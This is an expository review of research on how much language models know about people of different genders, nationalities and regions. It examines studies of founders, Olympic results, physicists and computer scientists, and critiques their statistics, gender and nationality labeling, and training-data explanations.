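Holmberg Sainte-Marie and Larivière study first names instead of assigning each person a gender. They place each name on a scale from feminine to masculine and compare how citations are distributed along it. Only clearly masculine names received more citations than their share of publications would predict. This method can't mislabel anyone, but its results are not directly about women and men.

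A study of model knowledge could similarly examine perceived gender by testing whether models recognise people with feminine names less often. On a scale built from American records, "feminine" would correctly describe the name Andrea, even though Tolvani is a man. The study would still need to account for name origin, because many names in the middle of the scale would be romanised Chinese names, whose bearers models may recognise less often for reasons other than perceived gender. Holmberg Sainte-Marie and Larivière partly address this by including only authors at American institutions, though many of those authors have names from elsewhere.

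## Measured differences between men and women

Most studies since 2024 have found that language models contain somewhat more information about men than about women. The gap is close to zero in some groups, though, and a few results show more information about women.

### Founders, Oscar winners and Nobel laureates

Rhue and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2024. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the two models' miss rates at temperature 0. The p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least as large as the measured one by chance if the model did equally well on both groups. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

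| List | Model | Miss rate, women | Miss rate, men | Printed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | GPT-3.5 | 94.0% | 95.0% | 0.580 |
| Founders | GPT-4 | 60.9% | 65.8% | 0.022 |
| Oscar winners | GPT-3.5 | 37.5% | 29.2% | 0.007 |
| Oscar winners | GPT-4 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 0.423 |
| Nobel laureates | GPT-3.5 | 24.1% | 35.2% | 0.000 |
| Nobel laureates | GPT-4 | 2.0% | 4.3% | 0.019 |

GPT-3.5 missed actresses more often than actors, but among Nobel laureates it missed women less often than men. Rhue and colleagues suggest that the model did better on whichever group was more prominent online.

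The p-values make these gaps look more certain than they are. Each Oscar has had about 95 winners, and the researchers asked about each winner five times. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation in the gap, depends on whether n counts winners or runs:

standard error = √[(0.375 × 0.625)/n + (0.292 × 0.708)/n]

The standard error of the 8.3-point gap is about 3 percentage points for 475 runs and 7 points for 95 winners. The printed p-value of 0.007 is correct only if every run counts separately. But at temperature 0 the five runs for each winner mostly repeat one answer, so the extra runs add little information. Counting each winner once gives a p-value of about 0.22. By the same reasoning, the p-values for the significant results on founders and laureates would probably rise to 0.1 or more.

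GPT-4's gaps on the two prize lists amount to one or two people. Its Oscar gap of 0.8 percentage points is less than one winner in 95. *Women and the Nobel Prize in the sciences* (2026) counts 30 women among 769 laureates in four disciplines. Even with literature added, Rhue and colleagues' Nobel list probably included about 40 women, so GPT-4's miss rate of 2.0% is about one of them.

Accepting any matching surname may also have favoured female laureates, because Marie Curie, Gerty Cori and May-Britt Moser each shared a prize with a husband who had the same surname.

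When asked who founded a company, GPT-4 refused more often if the founder was a man and gave a wrong name more often if the founder was a woman. Overall, it was slightly more likely to name a woman founder correctly, as the miss rate (refusals plus hallucinations) was 4.9 points higher for men. Since hallucinations were less common for men, the gap in refusals must have been larger than 4.9 points.

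The names GPT-4 returned leaned towards men. In answers about women's companies, 33% of the names were men's, while in answers about men's companies, 5% were women's. Some of the extra names may belong to real co-founders, because the model often listed several people. In law and policy, women were more than half of the founders but only about 20% of the people GPT-4 named.

Label errors can't explain the Oscar and Nobel results, because the winners' genders came from historical records. The founders' labels came from American first-name records. If ordinary labeling errors shrank the founders' gap by a tenth, the true gap would be 5.4 points instead of the measured 4.9. Founders whose names don't appear in those records received no label, and Rhue and colleagues don't report how many there were.

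### When the question leaves gender open

Some questions don't indicate whether the answer should be a woman or a man. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) tested three models, including ChatGPT-4 and GLM, by asking them to recommend academic papers. The gender mix of the recommended authors was almost identical to the real one. This doesn't rule out a knowledge gap, because a list can include the right share of women even if the model knows less about each woman than about each man.

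The result for sport was different. In *Sports and Women's Sports*, Biester (2025) asked six models who won the medals in 169 women's Olympic team events between 1988 and 2021, and in the 169 matching men's events. Some questions specified the women's or the men's event, while others did not specify gender, such as those about "the Rowing Coxed Eights event" of 2012.

Biester scored the countries in each answer with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing medallists and wrong ones. For questions that specified gender, the first column of the table below gives the men's average score minus the women's.

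When the question didn't mention gender, Biester scored an answer 1 if it gave only results labelled as men's, −1 if it gave only results labelled as women's, and 0 if it gave both. If the answer didn't mention gender either, Biester compared it with both sets of real results. In the coxed eights, the men's medals went to Germany, Canada and Britain, and the women's to the United States, Canada and the Netherlands. An answer of "Germany, Canada and Serbia" matches two of the men's medallists and one of the women's, so it scores 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33.

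| Model | Question specifies gender | Only the answer mentions gender | Neither mentions gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Nemo | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

None of the gaps in the first column is statistically significant, and four of the six slightly favour women. The models were about as accurate on women's results as on men's, but they tended to give the men's when the question allowed either. A researcher who asked only the open questions could wrongly conclude that the models lacked information about women. Some figures in the last column are based on few answers. For example, GPT-4o left gender out only 14% of the time, or in roughly 24 answers.

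The preference for men's events varied by sport. Averaged over all six models, the score for open questions was 0.43 in fencing, 0.36 in swimming and 0.05 in basketball, but −0.32 in artistic gymnastics, where the models favoured the women's event. Kalhor and Bahrak found a partly similar pattern when models made up people for different sports. The models invented more women for gymnastics and figure skating and almost none for football, wrestling, boxing or basketball. The two studies differ on basketball, where Biester found little preference in questions about real results.

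*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) suggests that newer models show a similar pattern. Six of the eight models tested shifted significantly towards men when the prompt didn't ask about gender. For 9 of the 22 roles, men made up at least 75% of the characters, which is about their share in film and television. The characters were fictional, so the study doesn't measure what models know about real people.

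Biester's results are almost free of label errors because each gender label comes from the event. Biester chose not to infer athletes' genders from their names, citing Gautam and colleagues among others. However, the answers are countries, so the study measures models' knowledge of women's and men's sport rather than of individual athletes.

### People whose gender a model mentions

One result seems to show that GPT-4.1 contains information about more women than men. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 million statements from the model, which describe about 1.2 million people. Researchers had collected the statements by prompting the model about one subject, then about everything named in the answer, and so on. Among people for whom the model gave a gender, women outnumbered men by 1.16 to 1. In Wikidata, by Kronk's count,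 men outnumber women by about 2.5 to 1.

But GPT-4.1 gave a gender for only about 22% of the people, so women could make up anywhere from about 12% to 90% of the total. If the other 78% had the same gender mix as Wikidata, women would make up about 34%.

GPT-4.1 probably labels politicians selectively too, stating gender more often for women. Among politicians with a stated gender, women outnumbered men by 3.12 to 1, which is far from the real ratio. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the high share of women to efforts to reduce gender bias during training, but they also observe that the model tends to state gender only when it is relevant to why someone is notable. Either way, a count of people doesn't show how much information the model has about each of them.

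### Physicists with similar careers

Liu and colleagues published their study of 100,000 physicists in November 2025. The table gives their estimates of the share of physicists each model recognised, before and after adjusting for citations, number of publications and career stage. The last row gives the share with a Wikipedia article.

| | Women, raw | Men, raw | Women, adjusted | Men, adjusted |
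|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80% | 2.79% | 1.52% | 2.34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.45% | 1.27% | 0.59% | 1.16% |
| GPT-4o | 0.24% | 0.83% | 0.45% | 0.69% |
| Wikipedia | 0.64% | 1.26% | 1.12% | 1.07% |

Differences in citations, output and career stage account for about 60% of the raw gap for Claude and GPT-4o, and 30% for Gemini. The remaining gaps all have p-values below 0.0001. The adjusted gap for Wikipedia slightly favours women but is not significant (p = 0.571). Liu and colleagues conclude that the models amplify gender disparities.

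The gap is small in absolute terms, despite its very small p-value. Among 1,000 women and 1,000 men with similar careers, Claude would recognise about 15 of the women and 23 of the men. In a sample of 100,000 people, a fifth of them women, a gap of just over 0.2 percentage points would be statistically significant at these recognition rates. The gap looks larger as a ratio, because Claude recognises men about one and a half times as often as comparable women.

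The gap matters more among scientists whom models often recognise. For authors with at least 10,000 citations, the estimates were:

| Model | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 81% | 11 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 71% | 14 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36% | 45% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 52% | 11 points |

DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight model, so the gap is not confined to proprietary systems. Liu and colleagues write that the gap shrinks among these authors. This is true of the ratio between men and women, but the gap in percentage points is many times larger than in the whole sample. They don't state whether these figures allow for differences in citations above the 10,000 threshold, which could explain some of the gap.

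Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on highly cited authors in three fields with more women. It recognised 46.9% of the men and 31.7% of the women in education, 57.1% and 47.5% in social science, and 45.9% and 43.0% in health sciences. None of these gaps is statistically significant alone. An average weighted towards the more precise estimates puts men ahead by about four points, with a margin of error of about four points, which is weaker evidence than the physics results. In the reverse test, in which the model had to name a scientist from facts about them, men had no clear lead even in physics.

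Label errors could explain part of the physics gap, because Liu and colleagues' gender check rejects even an accurate profile of a man wrongly labelled "woman". If 15% of the physicists are women and the labels are as accurate as Genderize.io's were in Lockhart and colleagues' survey, about 10% of the people labelled "woman" would be men. Correcting for their failed matches would reduce Claude's adjusted gap from 0.8 to about 0.7 points.

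Mislabelling could explain the whole gap only if about 35% of the people labelled "woman" were men, which is unlikely for the full sample. At the survey's error rates for Chinese scholars, however, 56% of those labelled "woman" would be men, so labelling errors alone could produce any gap among physicists with Chinese names.

The gender check also affects the comparison with Wikipedia. A physicist presumably counts as having an article whether or not the gender given in the article matches the label. If so, the check lowers the models' figures for women but not Wikipedia's, which weakens the claim that the models amplify the gap.

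### Computer scientists in 2026

Li and Shi's NameRank study, from July 2026, covers much newer models. Its 36 include GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, along with small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B. Li and Shi report these gender gaps:

| Group | Men | Women | Men's score minus women's | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science professors | 252 | 77 | 0.085 | 0.004 |
| Less prominent researchers from OpenAlex | 330 | 63 | 0.025 | 0.48 |
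| Less prominent researchers from Li's earlier benchmark | 60 | 22 | 0.055 | 0.33 |
| Writers | 62 | 80 | 0.015 | 0.38 |
| Comedians | 20 | 16 | 0.014 | 0.86 |
| Actors | 38 | 67 | 0.21 | below 0.001 |
| Athletes | 65 | 31 | 0.27 | below 0.001 |

A gap of 0.085 means that, on average, three more of the 36 models recognise a male professor than a female one. If the p-value comes from an ordinary comparison of averages, the true gap probably lies between 0.03 and 0.14. The same calculation gives ranges of about −0.04 to 0.09 and −0.06 to 0.17 for the two groups of less prominent researchers. These results don't show a gap, but they are consistent with the one among professors.

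None of these gaps is adjusted for other differences between the men and women. Li and Shi compared universities at similar citation levels, but they didn't compare men and women that way. If the male professors have more citations or more often work at universities such as MIT, whose faculty average 0.79, that could account for some of the 0.085 gap. Li and Shi also don't report the gender gap for each model, so it is unclear whether the strongest models have a smaller one.

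#### The people without a label

Li and Shi used gender-guesser to label people by first name and dropped everyone whose name it couldn't classify as male or female. This left 804 of the 1,210 working academics tested across the three academic groups, so about a third are missing from the comparison.

Li and Shi acknowledge that many of the people missing from the gender comparison have East Asian names. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) reports that gender-guesser classified about 90% of Western names in a database of 4.5 million scientists, but only about 10% of Chinese, Korean and Thai names. If those rates applied to NameRank's academics, people with Chinese, Korean or Thai names would make up about 30% of the academics but only 4% of those in the gender comparison.

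Their absence could change the result considerably. Suppose the 329 labelled professors have 165 colleagues without a label. The models recognise labelled men at a rate of 0.65, labelled women at 0.565, and everyone without a label at 0.39, whatever their gender. These invented rates keep the gap at 0.085 and give an overall average of 0.55, which is the real average for computer science faculty. The gap among all 494 professors then depends on how many of the unlabelled ones are women:

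| Women among the unlabelled professors | Gap among all professors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 |
| 23%, as among the labelled | 0.06 |
| 40% | 0.09 |

The measured gap of 0.085 may therefore be accurate for professors with Western names but too high for the whole faculty. Wrong gender labels probably matter less here, because most of the remaining names are clearly male or female. If the labeling errors were unrelated to whether a model recognized the professor, correcting them would make the gap slightly larger.

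Li and Shi write that separating gender from name origin would require manual checking or a classifier that works for East Asian names. Language models are not yet such a classifier, since in *Who Gets Counted?* they could label only a small part of the romanised Chinese names that other tools had left out.

### Should actors and athletes count?

The two largest gaps in NameRank are for actors and athletes. Li and Shi don't treat these gaps as evidence of bias because, they argue, the men and women in these samples differ in real fame. Their data give this argument some support, since recognition closely follows Wikipedia page views among actors (a correlation of 0.83) and athletes (0.86) but hardly follows them among computer science faculty (0.11).

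But these correlations don't show that the men in the samples were more famous than the women. Li and Shi don't report page views by gender. They could use the data they have to compare men and women with similar page views. If the gap disappeared, fame would be a good explanation for it.

Li and Shi also cite the tiny gaps among writers and comedians as confirmation. The result for writers is fairly precise, with a likely range of −0.02 to 0.05. With only 36 comedians, the range is about −0.14 to 0.17, so the true gap could be nearly as large as the one measured for actors. Neither result explains why the gap among actors is so large.

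The same objection applies to the professors, because the men and women in that sample may also differ in prominence, and Li and Shi didn't adjust for it. It would be more consistent to report all seven figures as raw disparities and leave their causes open. A user who asks about an actress is less likely to get a true answer, whether the cause is her fame or her gender.

Wrong gender labels are unlikely to have produced gaps as large as 0.21 and 0.27, and random errors would make the gaps look smaller. Dropped names could still have affected the gaps, particularly for athletes if many of them come from countries whose names gender-guesser can't classify.

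### The results compared

In the table below, positive gaps mean the models did better on men. The figures for Liu and colleagues' physicists are adjusted for citations, output and career stage.

| Study and group | Models | Source of gender labels | Gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhue and colleagues, founders | GPT-4 | First names | −4.9 points | Women |
| Rhue and colleagues, Oscar winners | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Historical records | 8.3 and 0.8 points | Men |
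| Rhue and colleagues, Nobel laureates | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Historical records | −11.1 and −2.3 points | Women |
| Biester, gender specified | Six models | Olympic event | −0.05 to 0.01 | No clear difference |
| Biester, gender not specified | Six models | Olympic event | 0.03 to 0.29 | Men's results |
| Ghosh and colleagues, people with a stated gender | GPT-4.1 | The model itself | 1.16 women per man | Unclear |
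| Liu and colleagues, physicists | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o | Not stated | 0.2 to 0.8 points | Men |
| Liu and colleagues, authors with 10,000 or more citations | The same three and DeepSeek-V3 | Not stated | 9 to 14 points | Men |
| Liu and colleagues, three other fields | GPT-4o | Not stated | 3 to 15 points | Men, not significant |
| Li and Shi, computer science professors | 36 models | First names | 8.5 points | Men |
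| Li and Shi, less prominent researchers | 36 models | First names | 2.5 and 5.5 points | Men, not significant |
| Li and Shi, writers and comedians | 36 models | First names | 1.5 and 1.4 points | No clear difference |
| Li and Shi, actors and athletes | 36 models | First names | 21 and 27 points | Men |

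## Measured differences by nationality and country

Gaps between regions can be much wider than gaps between women and men. After adjustment for citations, output and career stage, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised male physicists about 1.5 times as often as female physicists. It recognised physicists at North American institutions about four times as often as those at Asian institutions. The regional figures are based on where people work, which may not be where they are citizens.

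### Physicists, by region of employer

Liu and colleagues grouped their 100,000 physicists by the region of the institution where each worked. The table gives the adjusted share that each model recognised and the adjusted share with a Wikipedia article.

| Region of employer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 3.28% | 1.64% | 1.02% | 1.63% |
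| Oceania | 2.30% | 1.26% | 0.59% | 1.42% |
| Western Europe | 2.30% | 1.09% | 0.58% | 1.06% |
| Eastern Europe | 2.04% | 0.83% | 0.58% | 0.69% |
| Latin America | 1.21% | 0.41% | 0.26% | 0.53% |
| Africa | 0.90% | 0.60% | 0.37% | 0.55% |
| Asia | 0.78% | 0.65% | 0.31% | 0.60% |

North America leads in every column. Claude did worst on Asia, while Gemini and GPT-4o did worst on Latin America. The estimates for Africa and Oceania are the least precise. For example, GPT-4o's true figure for Africa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.69%.

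Compared with Wikipedia, only Claude clearly amplifies existing inequalities between regions, though Liu and colleagues write that models may do so. Physicists in North America are 2.7 times as likely as those in Asia to have a Wikipedia article. The corresponding ratio is 4.2 for Claude, 2.5 for Gemini and 3.3 for GPT-4o, though GPT-4o's is too imprecise to distinguish from Wikipedia's. Despite its large regional gap, Wikipedia has no significant gender gap after adjustment.

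Shared names probably explain part of the low figure for Asia, because the prompt gave no details to distinguish one Wei Zhang from another. They are less likely to explain the figures for Latin America and Africa, where recognition was also far below the North American level.

Migration also affects these figures, because a profile passed only if its region matched the person's record exactly. If a physicist moved from Beijing to Boston last year and a model's profile lists the Beijing job, the profile counts as a failure for North America. Such errors lower the figures for regions that attract many researchers, so North America's real lead may be larger than the table shows.

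### Computer scientists, by country and university

Li and Shi grouped computer science professors by the country of their employer:

| Country of employer | Average NameRank | Professors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.64 | 206 |
| United Kingdom | 0.64 | 10 |
| Hong Kong | 0.59 | 8 |
| Canada | 0.58 | 8 |
| China | 0.33 | 8 |
| India | 0.26 | fewer than 8 |

On average, 23 of the 36 models recognise a professor in the United States, 12 recognise one in China and 9 recognise one in India. Only the American group is well sampled, although Li and Shi describe the whole contrast that way. The average share of models that recognise a professor is 0.31 higher for the United States than for China. If this share varies among the eight professors in China about as much as it appears to among all the professors, the gap has a margin of error of about 0.19. A gap probably exists, but it could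 be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.50.

The country averages also don't adjust for citations. Li and Shi argue that the same research output spreads further when it comes from the United States because people there write more about it in English. However, their comparison at similar citation levels covers American universities, not countries.

Without controlling for citations, professors at MIT average 0.79, those at Berkeley 0.76 and those at Michigan 0.62. When Li and Shi sampled researchers with between 500 and 30,000 citations, MIT and Berkeley still scored higher than UC San Diego and UC Irvine.

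The range is too wide to rule out differences in output. Li and Shi also sorted 603 researchers in the same range by h-index, the largest number h for which a person has h papers with at least h citations each. The average score rose from 0.18 in the lowest tenth to 0.60 in the highest. If MIT's researchers tend to be near the top of the range, that could explain part of their lead.

Li and Shi also compared people who hold the same award. Among gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, those who made their careers in the United States score higher than those who made them in non-English-speaking countries. Li and Shi grouped medallists by the country of their career, which may differ from the country they competed for. The two groups may also have published different amounts since winning their medals.

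### East Asian names

Li's earlier benchmark grouped people by the form of their names, regardless of nationality, so a Wei Zhang from San Francisco belongs in the same group as a Wei Zhang from Shanghai. It compared "common East Asian" names, such as two-character Chinese names and names with only an initial before the surname, with distinctively spelled names.

The sample contained 345 computer scientists, with citation counts ranging from a handful to tens of thousands. Li asked 140 models for each person's subfield and for one paper, system, institution or co-author associated with the person's work. An answer earned full marks for getting both parts right and half marks for the subfield alone. After accounting for citations, recognition was 22.6% for the common East Asian names and 44.6% for the distinctive ones.

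Name collisions, in which two researchers have the same name, could explain anything from a little to nearly all of this difference. If models were equally accurate on both groups except that they failed every question about someone with a namesake, about half of the researchers with common East Asian names would need a namesake to produce the gap. Li found 59 collisions, which would be enough only if nearly all of them were in the East Asian group and that group had at most about 120 members.

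Taking citations into account may also exaggerate the gap when a database credits people with their namesakes' papers. Because of this error, two researchers with Chinese names appeared to have about 45,000 citations each, but models recognised them only 6% and 1% of the time.

Common names cause problems outside East Asia too. Eric Mitchell led the work on DPO, a well-known method for training language models, and has about 15,000 citations, but his recognition rate was only 57%. Li points out that a film director and several other professionals dominate web results for his name.

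### Asking in Chinese

A model might hold facts about Chinese researchers that it can state only when asked in Chinese. To test this, Li and Shi translated their question and put it to all 36 models, 16 of which come from Chinese developers. The test covered 240 names, including these groups:

| Group | Names | Score in English | Score in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners of a Microsoft Research Asia PhD fellowship | 30 | 0.166 | 0.183 |
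| Authors of the DeepSeek-V3 report | 69 | 0.069 | 0.075 |
| Gold medallists in China's informatics olympiad | 29 | 0.086 | 0.084 |
| Gold medallists in China's mathematics olympiad | 30 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| Writers | 5 | 0.906 | 0.872 |
| Politicians | 5 | 0.900 | 0.861 |

Changing the language made almost no difference. Models from Chinese developers gained 0.002 on average, and Western models lost 0.005. Li and Shi conclude that models store this kind of knowledge independently of language.

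A few individual scores changed more. Three models recognised one fellowship winner in English and eight in Chinese, while seven fewer models recognised the creator of LangChain, a programming tool, in Chinese than in English. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since about one verdict in ten changed even when Li and Shi reworded the question in English.

The 240 names did not include the computer science professors, so the test doesn't directly show whether China's score of 0.33 would rise. The test also covered only one language besides English, so a question in Portuguese might still help with someone like Andrea Tolvani, who publishes in that language.

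### Problems with nationality labels

The country of a researcher's employer is easy to find in publication databases, but grouping researchers by it hides migration. Suppose 20 of 100 Brazilian researchers move to the United States, and a model recognises 14 of them and 16 of the 80 who stay. The recognition rate is 30% for Brazilian citizens but only 20% for researchers employed in Brazil, because the emigrants count towards the American rate instead. Both rates are correct, but the first measures recognition by nationality and the second by country of employment.

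Citizenship can be ambiguous too. Tolvani has Argentine and Italian passports, so a study has to either ignore one of them or count him in both groups, depending on how many nationalities it allows per person. Borders and states also change. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw when it belonged to the Russian Empire, considered herself Polish and became a French citizen through marriage, so a database could reasonably list her as Russian, Polish or French.

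Researchers who lack citizenship records may guess nationality from names. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* describes a method in which a language model lists up to four public figures and up to four athletes or entertainers with the same or a similar name. The most frequent nationality among them becomes the label. For 17 to 18% of names, the model listed nobody and instead predicted nationality directly from the name.

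The method was right for 81.7% of names across 99 nationalities. The source data covered 173 countries, but the study left out the 74 that had fewer than 500 names each. The model can only choose from the 99 nationalities, so it would mislabel everyone from the other 74 countries.

This method is particularly unsuitable for studying what models know. A model that knows a person can recall that person's nationality, but otherwise it gives the nationality of a more famous namesake. It would probably give Tolvani the nationality of the footballer who shares his name. The errors would therefore mostly affect people the model doesn't know, as they do when a model labels gender.

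First names also spread between countries. In *Obscured but Not Erased*, Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025) tested models for stereotypes using typical first names for 68 nationalities. They note that Mohammed, a name traditionally associated with the Middle East, is now among the most registered names in the United Kingdom. A label based on that name may be a reasonable guess about family origin but wrong about citizenship.

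### How the choice of questions affects country gaps

Even with perfect labels, the choice of questions can create a gap between countries or hide one. SimpleQA, a widely used test that OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, and the answer to 23% of them is a person.

Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) found in *Whose Facts Count?* that 362 of these questions, or 8.4%, concern the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But 128 of those are about Colombia, and one contributor wrote 117 of them, all asking when a municipality was founded. Without the Colombian questions, the Global South accounts for 234, or 5.4% of the test.

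A cluster like this, which comes from one contributor's interest in Colombian towns, can create an apparent disparity between regions. If a model answered 40% of all other questions correctly in every region but missed all 117 founding dates, it would score 27% on the Global South and 40% on everything else, a gap of 13 points.

Selecting difficult questions can hide a gap between nationalities. OpenAI chose questions partly because GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 struggled with them. For example, a model might correctly answer 80% of the candidate questions about American scientists and 40% of those about Colombian scientists. In the extreme case where the test kept only the questions this model got wrong, the model would score zero on both groups.

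The sources also limit who can appear in the test. Zahra and colleagues classed 99% of the 15,401 web links behind the answers as English-language sources. Someone known mainly through Brazilian newspapers is unlikely to appear in such a test, so it can't show whether models can correctly answer questions about that person.

Zahra and colleagues also scored each question for cultural narrowness, but those scores are weaker evidence than the counts. Two raters agreed less often than expected by chance on whether questions marginalised the Global South.

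#### Two studies of countries, not people

Two studies used national statistics to test what models know about countries, so their results don't show what models know about the people who live there.

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models from 2023 on their recall of 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and access to electricity, for about 200 countries. The models' errors were about 1.5 times as large for Sub-Saharan Africa as for North America.

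Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, expected a similar pattern but found the reverse. Hung tested four newer models with questions about 18 indicators, mostly related to AI, such as patents, publications and laws. Hung counted a figure within 10% of the recorded value as accurate and any other figure as a fabrication. The models almost never declined to answer.

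The models answered 35.1% of questions about African countries accurately, and 24.4% of questions about European ones. The two models from Chinese developers fabricated 65.2% of their answers about the Global South and 77.2% about the richer Global North. The two Western models fabricated 68.8% and 78.8%, respectively.

The mix of questions differed between countries, so these results don't necessarily mean that the models know more about poorer countries. The hardest questions were about the size of the AI models each country had released and the computing power used to train them. These questions covered at most 25 countries, and the four models tested got 1.8% of them right. Questions about security breaches covered 36 countries, mostly in Europe. Hung's regression adjusts for broad themes such as safety and security, but not for each indicator.

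Some answers are also easier to guess for poorer countries. A model that knows nothing about a small country's parliament could correctly answer that it passed no AI laws in 2023. Guessing may instead favour rich countries on the World Bank questions, since a model can safely guess that everyone in a rich country has electricity. Guessing could also distort a test about people if it asked where they studied, because the answer is easier to guess in a country with only one large university.

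### Gender and country together

Researchers have barely measured how gender and nationality combine. Liu and colleagues estimated the gaps for gender and region separately. Li and Shi studied only eight professors in China, too few to divide by gender, and the tool they used to label gender can't classify most Chinese names.

Separate estimates of the gender and regional gaps can mislead if women and men tend to work in different regions. Liu and colleagues do not list region among the controls for their gender gap. Suppose Claude recognised 3.3% of physicists in North America and 0.8% in Asia, regardless of gender. If 50% of the men and 40% of the women worked in North America, and the rest in Asia, Claude would recognise 2.05% of the men and 1.80% of the women.

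That gap of 0.25 percentage points would come entirely from where people work. For location to account for Claude's whole adjusted gender gap of 0.8 points, the shares of men and women working in North America would have to differ by about 33 points, which seems unlikely.

Separate estimates for gender and region also don't show how large the gender gap is within each region. For example, Claude might recognise 3.6% of men and 2.4% of women in North America, and 0.9% of men and 0.6% of women in Asia. In both regions, men would be 1.5 times as likely as women to be recognised, but the gap would be 1.2 percentage points in North America and 0.3 in Asia. A man in North America would be six times as likely to be recognised as a woman in Asia.

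The real pattern could be quite different. Finding it requires recognition rates for women and men within each region, and Liu and colleagues' sample may be large enough to provide them. But gender labels based on romanised names are least reliable for many of the physicists in Asia, so a trustworthy comparison would probably need some of these physicists to report their own gender.

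## Why models know more about some people

Before a model can name Andrea Tolvani's battery coating, somebody has to write about the coating and mention him. A developer then has to include that text in the training data, and the data has to connect his name with the coating often enough for the model to learn the link. Finally, the model has to answer instead of refusing. A gap between women and men, or between countries, can begin at any of these steps.

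### Who gets written about, and where

Wikipedia is one of the easier sources to study because its edit history is public. In *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, Kraft and Soulier (2024) cite a 2023 report that women made up 13% of active editors on Wikipedia and its sister projects, and evidence that more than half of editors were in Western Europe in 2018. They also cite research that found people from marginalised groups face a higher standard of notability, the test a person must pass to get an article.

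Adding facts from a source that covers more men than women does not necessarily narrow the gap in a model's accuracy between the two. Kraft and Soulier tested RoBERTa, an older language model, and two versions of it that developers had enriched with facts from Wikidata, where men far outnumber women. The models filled in blanks such as a person's birthplace or employer. RoBERTa was right 19.4% of the time for men and 12.7% for women. One enriched version scored 18.8% for men and 13.1% for women, and the other scored 21.0% for men and 13.8% for women. These gaps are not adjusted for fame, so they may exist because the men in the test were more famous.

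Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training text, but researchers can examine open collections. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched five of them, all mainly or entirely in English. For each question in a large trivia set, they counted the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. The rank correlations of these counts between collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so facts that were rare in one were usually rare in the others. If one company's model lacks information about a person, a competitor's may therefore lack it too.

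The emphasis on English in training text probably affects which countries' people a model knows about. English-speaking nations account for almost 44% of the nationalities in the GPT-4.1 statements that Ghosh and colleagues analysed. The researchers attribute this to the model's training text, which OpenAI has not published.

Li and Shi offer some evidence that the attention an event gets in English matters more than where it happens. They tested models on 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 that had their own English Wikipedia articles, and measured attention by the articles' page views. Average recognition rose from 61% for the least-viewed tenth of events to 95% for the most-viewed tenth. Among events with similar page views, those in East Asia, Latin America, Africa and most other regions scored within three points of those in Anglo-America and Oceania. Only events in South and Southeast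 Asia scored clearly lower, by about seven points. But the sample excluded events without an English article, and some regions may be at the greatest disadvantage on those events.

### From documents to answers

Models answer questions more accurately when their training data contains more relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. People given the background text did best on the questions with few relevant documents, so those questions weren't harder in themselves.

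To test whether the documents cause the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model twice. Before the second run, they deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. It also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may account for some of the drop.

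How often a name appears together with a fact is a better predictor of whether a model knows that fact than how often the name appears overall. When the subject and answer of a question appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them no longer predicted whether the model was right. In *LMEnt* (2025), small models answered 7.4% of questions correctly overall, but 66% when the subject and answer often appeared together in the training text.

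*MemoReason* (2026) gave a model 100 documents and compared its answers when the names were real with its answers when they were invented. The average frequency of the real names in the training data did not clearly predict how much better the model did with them (a correlation of −0.10, with a margin of error that includes zero). Because the model had the document to read, this result is weak evidence about recall from memory.

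Li uses the term "effective mention frequency" for the number of training documents that state a particular fact and attach it to the right name. For prominent institutions and places, models got names right 73% of the time but founding or opening years only 47%. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them give the year it opened. Similarly, a thousand papers could cite Tolvani in their reference lists without connecting him with the coating.

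A model's accuracy about a person also depends on which name the question uses. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions about people and other subjects under different names. One model correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Changes in spelling or punctuation affected answers less than alternative names and abbreviations did. Accuracy was associated both with how often that form of the name appeared in the training text and with how often the person appeared under any name.

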